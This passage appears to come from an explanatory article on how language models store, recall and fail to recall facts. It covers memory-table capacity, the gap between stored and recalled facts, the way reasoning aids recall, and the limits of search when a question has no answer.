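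The factual gain may be small because, as Allen-Zhu and Li found, idle experts store nearly as much per parameter as an ordinary network, so exchanging them for a table adds little capacity. To hold many more facts, a model needs a bigger table. A table with 18.5 billion parameters brought the PopQA score to 21.2%, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in its tables. A computer can keep such tables in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics chip, because the row numbers depend only on the text and it can fetch the rows in advance.

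The benchmarks in both comparisons measure accuracy. A model that can access more facts has fewer occasions to fabricate an answer, but accuracy scores don't show whether it guesses less often when it still lacks the answer.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a fact is missing from a model's parameters. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original article up to the point where the fact appears and asking it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the article, two of them in reverse (for example, which band first played at a club, instead of where the band first played).

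Model size mainly affected how many facts a model stored. Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. As these models grew, more of their errors came from facts they had stored but couldn't recall. At their peak, these facts made up 40% of all facts without reasoning and 33% with it. The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95–98% of the facts but still couldn't recall about 26–34% without reasoning and 11–12% with it.

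In models trained to reason, thinking before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Reasoning can therefore help the smallest Gemma much less, because it had stored only about 15% of the facts.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at either of two tasks when given around 100 words of helpful context, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour in training, so the high storage rates don't extend to a birthday that appears on one obscure page.

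Reasoning can help even when a question involves no steps, partly because it gives the model extra computation. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, and accuracy on SimpleQA Verified still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The facts the model recalls while reasoning also help. When the researchers took a short list of related facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the list with reasoning switched off, they recovered most of the benefit.

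They measured most of this benefit by whether at least one of up to 100 attempts was right, which is a generous test. A model guessing a birthday at random would have a 24% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. A model trying to recall related facts may also make them up, and Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning with false intermediate facts led to false answers more often. This is probably a bigger problem for small models, which store fewer true facts.

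More reasoning did not make o4-mini better at declining unanswerable questions either. When Xie and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from low to high, with search available, the share of answerable questions it got right rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, but the share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. The cost per correct response nearly tripled.

### Answers that are recorded nowhere

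Even a perfect search can't find facts that its documents leave out. By Turing's estimate, a collection's singleton rate is roughly the share of new questions, drawn in the same way, that it can't answer. A larger or newer collection may lower this share, but some facts, such as what most people had for lunch last Tuesday, were never written down.

Other questions have no answer because they assume something false. *Search From the Start* (2026) tested a fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters on 500 questions. With search, it got 34% right when the question's premise was true and 6.5% when it was false.

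Xie and colleagues found that models decline more often when the retrieved text indicates that a question has no answer. An article on how tigers give birth can show that they don't lay eggs, but hardly any page states that a stranger's birthday is unknown. The model has to infer this from a search that finds nothing. In the experiments with o4-mini, accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while the model's ability to decline unanswerable ones kept getting worse with further searches. A developer can limit the number of searches, but the model still needs training to say "I don't know" when they fail.
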